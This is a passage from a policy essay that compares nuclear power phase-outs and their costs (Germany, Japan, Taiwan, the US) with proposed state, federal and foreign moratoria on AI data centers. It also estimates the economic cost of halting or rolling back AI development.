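Delay alone raises the cost by 20%. Delay, rework and high interest together multiply it by 2.4, because the utility pays a higher rate on a larger sum for longer. The last row somewhat overstates the cost, since high interest rates in those years partly reflected inflation, which also reduced the real value of the debt.

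Delays cost the most late in a project. If the plant in the first row stood finished for a year while the owner waited for a license, interest would add about $600 million. Pielke gives a similar figure, $700 million a year on a $10 billion project at 7% interest, but applies it to the review before construction, before the utility has borrowed most of the money.

Late delays would hurt a data center far more. If the $40 billion data center in the earlier example stood complete but idle for a year, the owner would pay $2.8 billion in interest and lose a fifth of the life of its chips and servers, worth another $5 billion. But unlike reactor builders, developers usually finish a large site in one to three years, which leaves regulators little time to change the rules midway, and they can send the chips somewhere else.

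### What caused the rise in costs

Supporters of nuclear power tend to blame regulation for rising costs. *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, an essay from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, argues that neither a lack of standard designs nor a lack of public ownership can explain why costs rose in so many countries.

The most careful accounting partly supports that view. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the cost of one standard American reactor design into 61 items and attributes 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) traces most of the rise in capital costs to work done for accountability, including regulatory reviews, inspection and testing.

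But 72% is the share of indirect costs, which include the costs of both bad management and regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate the effect of regulation on cost for only one part of the plant, the airtight containment building around the reactor. They attribute about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures that slowed work on site. The Institute for Progress cites this as evidence that regulation caused at least 30% of the cost increase for whole plants. This overstates the finding, because the direct cost of the containment building was only 3 to 4% of a plant's total.

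Poor management caused much of the damage. Some builders started work with as little as 10% of the design complete. American companies also built dozens of different designs, whereas South Korea settled on one in 1984 and kept building it. According to Pielke, the cost of a Korean reactor fell by about half between 1972 and 1997, although the Institute for Progress notes that the figures come from the Korean utility and that nobody has independently audited them.

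Koomey and Hultman think the larger causes lay outside the industry. American electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only about 3% a year after the oil shocks. Utilities had ordered plants for the faster growth. They normally aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but they had 35% more by 1975 and stayed above 30% until at least 1984. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980. About 40% of all cancellations came before 1979, so Three Mile Island can't have caused them. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

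Much of this dispute disappears if we separate why reactors under construction became so expensive from why utilities stopped ordering new ones. Changing rules and poor management explain the high costs. They explain less about the lack of new orders, because orders collapsed soon after the 1973 oil shock, when demand growth slowed. Rules written after 1979 could then keep orders from recovering. Komanoff told an anti-nuclear rally in 1979 that nuclear power was finished in the United States, but now supports building more reactors (Komanoff 2026, *Nuclear Power*).

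AI lacks the weak demand that helped stop nuclear construction. Electricity companies in the late 1970s were looking for reasons to cancel plants, whereas AI developers are competing for sites and power. In New York alone, projects requesting nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting for a grid connection in May 2026, and more than eight of those gigawatts had joined the queue in 2025. Developers this eager to build will accept higher costs and longer reviews that would have led a utility in 1978 to give up.

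### California's ban and the Supreme Court

State governments had a more direct way to stop reactors. A 1976 California law bars the state from certifying a new nuclear plant until its energy commission finds that a federally approved technology exists for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste. Pacific Gas & Electric, a utility that planned more reactors, sued. It argued that the federal Atomic Energy Act reserved the regulation of nuclear safety for the federal government. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher level of government removes a lower one's power to make rules.

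In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld California's law. The justices agreed that a state may not block a reactor because it thinks the reactor unsafe, but they accepted California's argument that the law's purpose was economic. If utilities had nowhere to send spent fuel, storage might fill up and reactors might have to shut, leaving customers to pay for replacement power. Reilly explains in the *Indiana Law Journal* that states kept their traditional authority over the need for power plants and their cost.

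The law professor Tarlock (1983) approved of the result but complained that the Court had given little guidance on preemption. Safety and financial concerns are hard to separate, because the same worry about waste can be either. The justices declined to look for the legislators' real motives, so a state that feared reactors could ban them by citing cost as the reason.

The United States still has no permanent disposal site, so California's condition has not been met and its ban has lasted 50 years. Fourteen states adopted restrictions on new reactors, and almost half of them have lifted those restrictions in the past decade, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). California is one of eight states that keep long-standing moratoria, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*, though Canary Media reports that California legislators introduced a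 repeal bill this year.

The ruling suggests that if Congress took over the regulation of AI safety, states could probably no longer ban a data center because of the models inside it, but they could still block it to protect electricity customers. That suits the current campaigns against data centers, which are mostly about utility bills and water. But a developer can often meet an economic objection, for example by paying for a new power plant. California's condition lasted because no utility could meet it, however much it spent.

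### New York, Maine and the other states

New York was the first to stop new large data centers statewide. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed an executive order that pauses certain state environmental permits for data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. Some news reports have given the limit as 20 megawatts, which is the figure in a stricter bill the legislature passed on 4 June. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the order and the bill, confirms the difference.

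Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported that the pause would last up to one year. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the order has no set end date and lasts until a state agency finishes reviewing how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

| | New York order | New York bill | Maine bill |
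|---|---|---|---|
| Size covered | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more | Over 20 MW |
| Length | Until the review is complete | One year | 18 months |
| Projects that may continue | Those whose state applications were complete by 14 July | Those under construction when the law takes effect | No exemption for a project in Jay |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Not yet signed | Vetoed in April |

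The bill passed by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. It would also set separate electricity and water rates for data centers and add rules on renewable energy and labor. The Business Council of New York State called the bill's demands unworkable. Ed Nadeau, president of the state's pipe trades union, objected only to the freeze, according to Inside Climate News's *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. "We want these jobs," he said.

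Hochul has until 31 December to sign the bill, which dies if she does nothing, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com. Dalban (2026) reported on 2 December in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that the bill had not yet reached her. The Rockland County Business Journal predicted in July that she would veto it because her order already covers the largest projects.

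Maine came close to acting earlier, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed its bill after legislators refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). The state still ended its tax incentives for data centers and set up a council to propose rules. By July, legislators in fourteen states had introduced restrictions on new data centers.

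Size limits in these bills range from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 megawatts in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin, according to the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research center at the State University of New York. Only Wisconsin's bill resembles a phase-out, because it would forbid the operation of existing data centers, while the others would at most halt growth.

### Congress and the president

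In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes safeguards. These would include government review of AI products before release, worker protections and a guarantee that data centers don't raise household electricity bills. The bill would also restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without similar rules.

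This proposal comes closer to halting frontier AI than any state's does, because ending the pause would depend partly on whether the models are safe. It is unlikely to become law. Congress has not passed it, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in January. The new Democratic majorities could reintroduce it, but President Trump wants more data centers and could veto it.

The federal government has put more effort into limiting state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told advisers to draft a federal law overriding them, but to leave state rules on data center infrastructure alone, apart from general changes to permitting. Even the administration's plan would therefore allow a moratorium like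 New York's.

The federal government can also bypass local opposition. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centers. Local zoning usually has little force on federal land. States can overrule their towns too. Miklian found 438 data center bills in state legislatures, some of which would affect how much authority local councils keep.

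### What local restrictions have achieved

Most of the action so far has been local. Miklian counted 603 restrictions that local governments in 445 counties adopted between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. The records show no data center project in 256 of those counties, where councils were preparing for proposals that might come.

To test whether the restrictions stop construction, Miklian assembled an inventory of 2,191 data center projects and compared the 898 whose county and announcement month are known. For 110 of them, a local government in the same county adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. Construction had started on 16% of those by October 2026, against 47% of the rest. Most of that gap comes from timing, since developers announced 86 of the 110 projects only this year, leaving less time to start construction. When Miklian compared projects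 announced in the same month and allowed for their size, the gap shrank to 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2 points more, so the data are also consistent with no effect.

If the estimate is right, 7.9 percentage points of 110 projects is about nine data centers that would otherwise have started, compared with 388 recorded starts in the sample. It isn't yet possible to tell abandoned projects from relocated ones in the study, so some of the nine may have moved elsewhere.

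The estimate could be too low. Miklian matches projects to restrictions by county, but many rules come from cities and townships and apply only within their limits, so some of the 110 projects faced no restriction. It could also be too high, because at least ten of the group's 24 cancellations came before the restriction passed. The method also can't detect data centers that nobody proposed because a county had already restricted them.

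Oddly, construction had started more often in counties where residents had protested before the vote (17 of 71 projects) than in counties with no recorded protest (one of 39). Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something to organize against, but by then a new rule may be too late to stop the project. That seems right, though residents may also not protest because a project was never serious enough to worry them.

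Exemptions are the main reason a moratorium can pass easily and stop little construction. In March the council of Birmingham, Alabama, unanimously paused new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for 180 days, but it kept two projects already in permitting under the old rules. Independence, Missouri, exempted a data center planned by the AI cloud company Nebius, which was the project people were arguing about. In New York, the developer TeraWulf wants to turn a former power plant in Lansing into a 150-megawatt data center and says Hochul's order will not stop it.

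Councils grant these exemptions partly to avoid lawsuits over vested rights. Developers therefore hurry to file before a vote, and the projects furthest along, which are the most likely to open, are exempt. American utilities, by contrast, still needed an operating license after building a reactor, so new rules applied even to projects on which they had already spent billions. Data centers normally need no such license. The nearest equivalent is the electricity price, which regulators can change after a customer has moved in, so New York's proposed rates for data centers might eventually matter more than its one-year pause.

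### Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam

Three places abroad stopped new data centers before the current American campaigns began, all because of pressure on electricity or land.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when data centers used about 7% of its electricity. In 2022 the government invited developers to compete for a small amount of capacity under strict efficiency rules, and in 2023 it chose four proposals totaling about 80 megawatts. In 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more. While Singapore limited construction, developers built on a much larger scale in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait.

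The Irish grid ran short of capacity around Dublin. In 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to favor data centers that were outside strained areas or could supply their own power, and the operator EirGrid indicated that Dublin would have no room for new ones until about 2028. The regulator allowed new connections again in December 2025, on condition that new data centers provide enough generation or storage to cover their own demand and match most of their consumption with new renewable power. Despite the pause, data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, largely because companies that already had grid contracts kept expanding.

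Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped new data centers without warning in July 2019. About a year later they replaced the pause with rules that steered data centers into certain districts and limited their growth. Amsterdam has since become stricter again.

None of the three closed a working data center. Singapore and Ireland loosened their pauses by setting conditions that developers could meet if they spent enough. New York's review is likely to end the same way, since its purpose is to set standards for building data centers. Koomey, who now studies the energy use of computers, told Scientific American that "we need some data centers" and that the question is where to put them.

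### Whether blocked sites slow frontier training

Utilities had less choice about where to build reactors than AI companies have about where to build data centers. A utility in the 1970s served customers in a fixed territory, so a plant a thousand miles away was of no use to it. Even so, California's ban did not keep nuclear power out of the state, because Southern California Edison and other Californian utilities own shares of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. Training a model doesn't require quick responses to users, so the chips can be anywhere with enough electricity and a good data connection, including abroad.

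The odds also favor the developer. About 2,800 of the country's 3,222 counties had no recorded restriction in October. A company that wants to train a frontier model needs only a few very large sites in places that will accept them, so opponents have to win almost everywhere to stop it.

Blocking sites could still slow training if power is scarce. A developer who loses a site also loses its place in line for a grid connection, and a new connection can take years. A pause in a state with plenty of available power would therefore matter more than hundreds of county moratoria. Texas may be the most important case. If Governor Abbott's stop on data center permits lasted and other large states copied it, companies would have far fewer places to build.

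Under a construction ban, AI companies would have to divide a limited amount of compute between training new models and serving customers. A company could raise its prices or cut back free use and go on training as before. Because the ban leaves that choice to the company, voters might get slower and more expensive chatbots while the models they fear kept improving.

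## What leaving nuclear power cost, and what stopping AI would cost

Closing half of its nuclear capacity in 2011 cost Germany an estimated 3 to 8 billion euros a year for most of the following decade. The largest part of that cost was deaths from the extra air pollution from coal plants. Most Germans still supported the phase-out. A halt to AI would mainly deny people benefits they have never had, so the loss would be even easier to overlook. A rollback would take away services they use every day.

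### How to add up the cost of an exit

Economists compare the country that closed its reactors with an imagined version that kept them. The difference has four parts.

Net yearly cost = extra cost of replacement electricity + (extra CO2 × damage per tonne) + (extra deaths × value per life) − avoided accident and waste costs

The damage per tonne is an estimate of the harm that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to the world. AI Impacts uses the US government's figure of $51. The extra deaths come mostly from air pollution when coal and gas plants run more.

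The value per life comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $80 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $8 million to prevent one expected death. The value chosen often determines the result, so it should be stated.

The 2.4 billion euros that Germany paid the reactor owners does not belong in the total cost, because it transferred money from taxpayers to shareholders without using up any resources.

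### Germany's bill

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used a model to compare Germany's actual power supply with what it would have been if its reactors had kept running after 2011. They trained a machine-learning algorithm on data from German power plants from 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable output and limits on the grid, a method Deschenes (2022) describes in *Out of phase*. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after the model allowed for faster growth in renewables.

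AI Impacts reports figures from an earlier version of the study: $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 additional deaths a year, against $0.2 billion saved on accident risk and waste. The net cost is $3.2 billion before counting the deaths, and the full total depends on the dollar value assigned to a life.

| Value per life | Cost of 1,100 deaths | Net yearly cost |
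|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $3.3 billion | $6.5 billion |
| $5 million | $5.5 billion | $8.7 billion |
| $8 million | $8.8 billion | $12.0 billion |
| $11 million | $12.1 billion | $15.3 billion |

The published version gives a lower range of 3 to 8 billion euros, or very roughly $3.6 billion to $9.6 billion. A lower value per life can't be the only reason, because Jarvis and colleagues still attribute most of the cost to deaths. At the bottom of their range, the operating and climate costs must therefore also be well below $3.2 billion.

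The published range is a better estimate of the total than the table, which only shows how much the total depends on the value assigned to each life. The range comes to about 40 to 100 euros a year for each person in the population.

### Was the accident risk too low?

An average may hide the rare disaster that people feared, but a rough check is possible. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents that released large amounts of radiation, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 10,000 reactor-years. Germany closed eight reactors in 2011. In 2016, Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, about 180 billion euros.

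Expected yearly accident cost = 8 × (1 ÷ 10,000) × €180 billion = €144 million

This is close to the $0.2 billion that AI Impacts reports for accidents and waste together. An accident would have to cost about 3.75 trillion euros, more than Germany's economic output in 2019, to outweigh even 3 billion euros a year.

But two accidents are too few to establish the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be 3.6 times as high, and an accident near a large German city could cost far more than Fukushima did. At that higher rate, an accident costing about one trillion euros would match the lower estimate. A very cautious person could therefore defend the phase-out, but only by assuming the worst about both the rate and the damage. Jarvis and colleagues think policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger to justify it.

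### Did renewables make up the difference?

The main empirical reply is that the phase-out's effect on emissions was temporary. *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) compares Germany with a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted average of European countries that kept nuclear power, with weights chosen to match Germany's emissions before the phase-out. For about six years afterward, Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell more slowly than the synthetic country's. The gap began to close in 2017 and had disappeared by 2023, which the paper attributes mainly to the rapid growth of German renewables.

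This shows that a country can close its reactors and still cut emissions as fast as its neighbors. But Germany could have burned even less coal if it had built the same wind and solar plants and kept its reactors. The renewables boom offsets that extra coal only if the phase-out caused the boom, and Germany was already subsidizing renewables before 2011. Germany also trades electricity with the countries in the comparison, so some of the emissions it avoided may have occurred there instead.

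The evidence on prices is mixed too. Forecasters expected the phase-out to raise German wholesale prices by 4 to 12%, according to the review by Loiacono and colleagues, but later studies of actual prices found smaller effects or none. Deschenes and his coauthors, however, found higher wholesale prices.

Some estimates on the other side are much too high. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, an environmental group that favors nuclear power, attributes 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 24,000 deaths to the phase-out by March 2026. Since 2011 German reactors have generated about 1,160 terawatt-hours less than they would have at their 2010 rate. Dividing the emissions by the lost generation gives 0.82 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the standard figure for coal. WePlanet's total is therefore what we would expect if coal had replaced all the lost nuclear power, but imports and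 renewables replaced some of it.

### Cold homes in Japan

In Japan, people died because electricity became more expensive. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities between 2007 and 2014. Each region had a single power company, and the government had to approve its prices. As the reactors stopped, the companies burned imported fuel instead, and the share of electricity generated from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88%. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but by only 15% in Chugoku, which had used little nuclear power.

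Neidell and colleagues used these regional differences to measure the effect of price. Households cut their electricity use a month or two after each increase, especially in winter, when most Japanese homes rely on electric heating. The researchers found that very cold weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive. They estimate at least 1,280 additional deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014, and more than 4,500 in the whole country if the cities are typical.

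The same researchers compared the shutdown's estimated death toll with the accident's in a 2020 brief for the Cato Institute. The evacuation killed an estimated 1,232 people, and radiation is projected to eventually kill 130. The shutdown therefore probably killed more people in four years than the accident did.

Part of the price increase came from high world oil prices. Even Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, had a 14% increase. The study also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution. Japan's economy ministry estimated that replacement fuel cost 3.1 trillion yen a year, about 0.65% of GDP.

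### Shutdowns in the United States

American closures show that the effects of closing a reactor depend heavily on what replaces it. The San Onofre plant in California closed in 2012 because of faulty steam generators, and politics played little part. Davis and Hausman (2015), in *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure*, estimated how other power plants had responded to demand before the closure and used that pattern to predict which would replace the lost power. Gas plants within the state supplied most of it. Their costs rose by $350 million in the first year, and carbon dioxide emissions rose by 9 million tons, which did almost $320 million of damage.

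Running San Onofre had also cost about $350 million a year. Closing the plant probably made sense for its owners, but the climate damage puts the decision in doubt.

Closures did far more harm in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s because of coal. Stricter inspections after Three Mile Island led two nuclear plants there to shut down. Edson Severnini, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, found that coal replaced their output one for one. Energy Daily reported that babies born afterward in the most polluted counties weighed about 134 grams (5.4%) less on average.

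Freese, Chossiere and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Power Generation Phase-Outs Redistribute US Air Quality and Climate-Related Mortality Risk*, simulated closing every American reactor. On the existing grid, coal, gas and oil plants would fill the gap, and air pollution would kill an extra 5,200 people a year. With more renewables, there would be fewer of these deaths. In every scenario, Black Americans would breathe more pollution than any other group.

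### Taiwan's dependence on gas

Taiwan replaced its reactors largely with imported gas. Gas plants generated 89.2 terawatt-hours in the first eight months of 2025, 52% more than in the same months of 2019, according to The Star's *Taiwan bucks Asia’s clean-power drive with record gas burn* (2025). The power sector's gas consumption grew 34% between 2019 and 2025, according to Lovering, a smaller rise partly because newer plants get more electricity from the same gas.

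The phase-out explains only part of the increase in gas's share of Taiwan's electricity generation, because Taiwan was also trying to burn less coal. Nuclear power fell from 4% of generation in 2024 (Argus Media, 2025) to 1.1% in 2025 (Eco-Business, *Taiwan misses 2025 renewable target as coal power remains above goal*, 2026). Over the same period, coal's share fell from 39% to 35.4%, and gas rose from 42% to 47.8%.

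The risk of this strategy became clear in 2026, when war in the Middle East shut Qatar's largest gas export plant and almost closed the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar had supplied a third of Taiwan's liquefied gas, and the island had only 12 to 14 days of gas in stock, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported in March. The government turned back to coal and faced billions of dollars in extra spending on oil and gas, according to *Taiwan Pivots to Coal Power as War Disrupts Global LNG Market* (Ong, 2026). The state power company's average gas price in the first seven months of the year was 18% above the 2025 average, based on figures in a later Focus Taiwan (2026) report.

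A reactor holds more than a year of fuel, so it helps protect a country against a blockade or a war that cuts off fuel imports. Estimates based on ordinary years leave out this benefit, just as averages understate the danger of a meltdown.

### Who paid, and who noticed

In a 2015 survey, 81% of German residents supported the phase-out, according to Deschenes. He suggests that people remembered the fear after Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular power plant. About 900,000 people die in Germany every year, so 1,100 more deaths is an increase of about 0.1%. Victims and their families could not know that the phase-out had harmed them, so they never organized.

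Every household sees higher electricity prices on a bill that names its power company. *Electricity-market price and nuclear power plant shutdown* found that closing the San Onofre nuclear plant raised California's wholesale prices by $6 to $9 per megawatt-hour. If all of the roughly 230 terawatt-hours on the state's main grid had sold at the higher price, buyers would have paid $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion more a year. That is at least four times the extra cost of generation, and most of the difference would have gone to the owners of other power plants as profit.

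Governments often hold down electricity bills by shifting the cost to taxpayers, as Taiwan did by subsidizing its power company. When they can't, high prices can become a reason to reverse a phase-out, though deaths from pollution have rarely been one.

### What a halt to AI would cost

Users would lose nothing at first, but a halt would immediately reduce investment. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of about $650 billion that year, mostly on AI, up from about $400 billion in 2025. The increase equals about 0.8% of American GDP. Many of the chips and servers are imported, and imports don't count toward GDP, so the direct contribution to growth is probably closer to 0.4 percentage points. In a year when the economy grows by 2.5%, that would be about a sixth of the growth.

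A halt would not cancel all of this spending, because owners would still replace worn-out equipment. For the $40 billion data center in the earlier example, replacement takes about $5.75 billion a year. If 30 gigawatts of AI data centers were running and AI investment were $600 billion a year, replacement would take about $170 billion, and a halt would cancel the other $430 billion. After subtracting imports, demand in the United States might fall by 0.7% of GDP.

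Share prices would fall as well. If investors lost $5 trillion and spent three cents less for every dollar lost, that would take away another 0.5% of GDP. Together the two effects could turn an ordinary year into a very weak one. They would fade as builders, engineers and lenders found other work and interest rates fell. Japan, by contrast, had to pay for replacement fuel every year its reactors stayed off.

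Some AI companies might even gain. If demand kept growing while compute did not, prices would rise, and the owners of existing data centers would profit, as the owners of the other power plants in California did.

### What a rollback would add

A rollback would also take away services people already use. What customers pay for these services is a minimum estimate of their value, since nobody buys a service worth less to them than its price. Assume, as a round figure, that sales of frontier AI are $100 billion a year. To estimate the benefit to American consumers beyond what they pay, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked people how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. The answers implied a benefit of about $97 billion for 2024, when far fewer people used it. The two figures add up to about $200 billion a year, which still leaves out most of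 the benefit to businesses and to people in other countries.

A government that closed half of all AI data centers would destroy less than half of this value, because companies would drop the least useful work first.

| | Halt | Close half | Close all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment cancelled in the first year | $430 billion | $515 billion | $600 billion |
| Services lost each year, low estimate | None at first | $50–100 billion | $200 billion |
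| Pollution and climate damage avoided each year | None at first | $6 billion | $13 billion |

The last row shows the reverse of the nuclear case. Closing a reactor makes other plants burn more fuel, while closing a data center lets them burn less. AI Impacts gives three deaths and 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terawatt-hour of gas power. A one-gigawatt data center that ran on gas all year would therefore cause about 26 deaths and 4.4 million tonnes of emissions. At $8 million per life and $51 per tonne, that is about $430 million a year, which is small compared with the value of the data center's services.

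All these figures depend on round assumptions, but the middle row would probably grow fastest. A sudden closure would disrupt companies more as they build more of their work around AI, and they couldn't replace the tools overnight. Advance notice would reduce the damage, as it did for EnBW's customers when Obrigheim closed.

Letting existing models run would save everything in that row. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) proposes a halt of this kind. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international stop to the development of more capable AI. The plan would limit training compute and monitor large groups of chips. If governments didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off, which Barnett warns would make restraint far more expensive.

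The saving also depends on timing. A model that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If a halt comes after developers have built a model that is dangerous to use, governments would also have to control small groups of chips, and they could no longer safely leave everything running. A halt is cheapest before that point and before people depend on AI for much of their work.

### Why missing gains are easier to give up

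Americans gave up far more by not building reactors than Germans did by closing them. AI Impacts estimates that if the United States had kept nuclear construction cheap and used nuclear power to replace a fifth of its electricity from coal, it would save $16 billion a year in direct costs and about 20,000 lives. The savings would be smaller today because cheap gas has already replaced much of that coal, and the direct savings from replacing gas would be close to zero. Despite the losses, unbuilt reactors never decided an American election, because nobody had lost a job at one or seen a bill go up when it closed.

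Swiss voters behaved the same way when they accepted bans on new plants but refused to close old ones. People usually feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain of the same size. Those who would have gained also don't know who they are, so a patient whom a future drug might have cured can't campaign against the rule that delayed it.

The companies that expect to profit from the next AI models are much more eager to build than the utilities were, and they are rich and organized. Construction unions and towns hoping for tax revenue would also object. A halt would meet strong resistance from industry even if most voters hardly noticed it.

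### How large are the missing gains?

Estimates of AI's economic gains differ widely. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. A year earlier, economists at Goldman Sachs had estimated that it could raise world GDP by 7%. If American gains eventually reach one of these levels and a five-year halt delays them by five years, the United States would lose five years of the full gain, or about $1.5 trillion at the low estimate and $11 trillion at the high one.

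Acemoglu considered the tasks that models could speed up at the time, and models have improved a great deal since, so 1% now looks too low. But his approach also shows why a halt might cost less than the full delay. Businesses are still learning to use the models they have and could continue to do so during a halt, which would forgo only the gains that need better models. Barnett would also allow small training runs and models for narrow, safe purposes, which could preserve some of the scientific benefits.

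Optimists reply that the largest gains require better models. AI that did most research work could speed up medicine and energy technology, and a forecast based on office tasks leaves out those gains. If such AI eventually prevented 1% of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, a five-year delay would result in three million more deaths, many times the toll of all nuclear exits combined.

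The same arithmetic can justify a halt. Some researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone, about eight billion people. Three million is 0.04% of eight billion, so counting only lives, a five-year halt would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. For those who put the danger at several percent, a halt would need to remove only a small part of it. Others think the danger is close to zero, or that a delay would not reduce it, and so would expect a halt only to add deaths.

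In Germany, avoided accidents were the smallest item in the cost-benefit calculation, and 20,000 years of combined reactor operation limit how far anyone can reasonably revise that estimate. For AI, avoided accidents could be by far the largest item, and there is no comparable record to settle disagreements about their size.

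## Why governments reversed their nuclear exits

Eight countries have reversed a nuclear exit at least in part, six of them since 2022. Expensive gas was the most common reason, and in several cases the party that had wanted the exit weakened it while in office. Outside South Korea, no reversal has yet led anyone to start building a reactor.

### Sweden and Japan

In 1987, seven years after its 1980 vote, Sweden went beyond banning new reactors and made it illegal to draw designs, calculate costs or order equipment for one. Critics called this the "thought ban", and parliament removed it in 2006. The phase-out had already lost its deadline in 1997, when the Social Democrats and two smaller parties agreed to drop the 2010 closing date. The Centre Party, which had led the opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s, joined a center-right government in 2006 and gave way on nuclear power in 2009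 as part of a climate and energy deal. In June 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace the ten remaining reactors, at the existing sites and without subsidy.

Sweden ended its phase-out in 2010 by allowing companies to replace its ten remaining reactors, but no company did. Electricity was cheap and the state taxed reactor capacity, so owners closed four of the ten between 2015 and 2020, twice as many as the phase-out had closed. A right-wing government that took office in 2022 removed the limits on the number of reactors and their sites, and in 2025 parliament approved state loans and price guarantees for new ones. The state company Vattenfall has been planning small reactors beside its Ringhals plant, but construction has not started.

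Japan never passed a phase-out law. In September 2012 its government announced a goal of ending nuclear power in the 2030s, but it lost an election three months later. The Liberal Democrats, back in power and facing a large bill for imported fuel, kept nuclear power in their 2014 energy plan. The first reactor to meet the new safety rules restarted in August 2015.

Progress since then has been slow, because each restart needs the regulator's approval and, in practice, the consent of local politicians. According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, 15 of the country's 33 reactors have restarted, with 14.6 of its 33.1 gigawatts of capacity. The latest is unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant owned by TEPCO, which also owns the wrecked Fukushima plant. The unit resumed commercial operation in April 2026 after more than 14 years offline (Dalton, 2026, *Japan's Kashiwazaki Kariwa-6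 Resumes Commercial Operation After More Than 14 Years Offline*). The government's spokesman, Minoru Kihara, justified the restart by citing electricity supply, prices and the need for low-carbon power (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Japan's TEPCO Restarts Nuclear Reactor for First Time Since Fukushima Disaster*). TEPCO has put off restarting unit 7 until 2029 or 2030, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

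### South Korea

President Moon Jae-in's 2017 policy would have ended nuclear power in South Korea over about 45 years, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Korea*. Yoon Suk-yeol won the presidency in March 2022 promising to scrap the phase-out, and the next year his government revived Shin Hanul 3 and 4, two reactors that Moon had stopped. Construction of the first began in May 2025.

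More telling, Moon's own party also came to back new reactors after it returned to power in June 2025 under Lee Jae-myung. Lee asked for a review of plans for two more large reactors and pointed out that a nuclear plant takes at least 15 years to build. His energy minister, Kim Sung-hwan, had called phase-outs an irreversible global trend (Financial News, 2026). In January 2026 the ministry commissioned opinion polls, in which 89.5% of 3,024 people called nuclear power necessary, according to Power Technology's *South Korea targets two new nuclear reactors*. That is weak evidence of support for expansion, since someone can think existing reactors necessary without wanting more. But over 60% also wanted the planned reactors to go ahead, even though respondents put renewables first among the sources to expand. On 26 January the government confirmed both reactors, more than eight and a half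 years after Moon had announced the phase-out (Financial News, 2026). In June, according to World Nuclear Association's *South Korea*, the state nuclear company chose a candidate site at Yeongdeok, where Moon's government had cancelled an earlier project.

### Belgium and Spain

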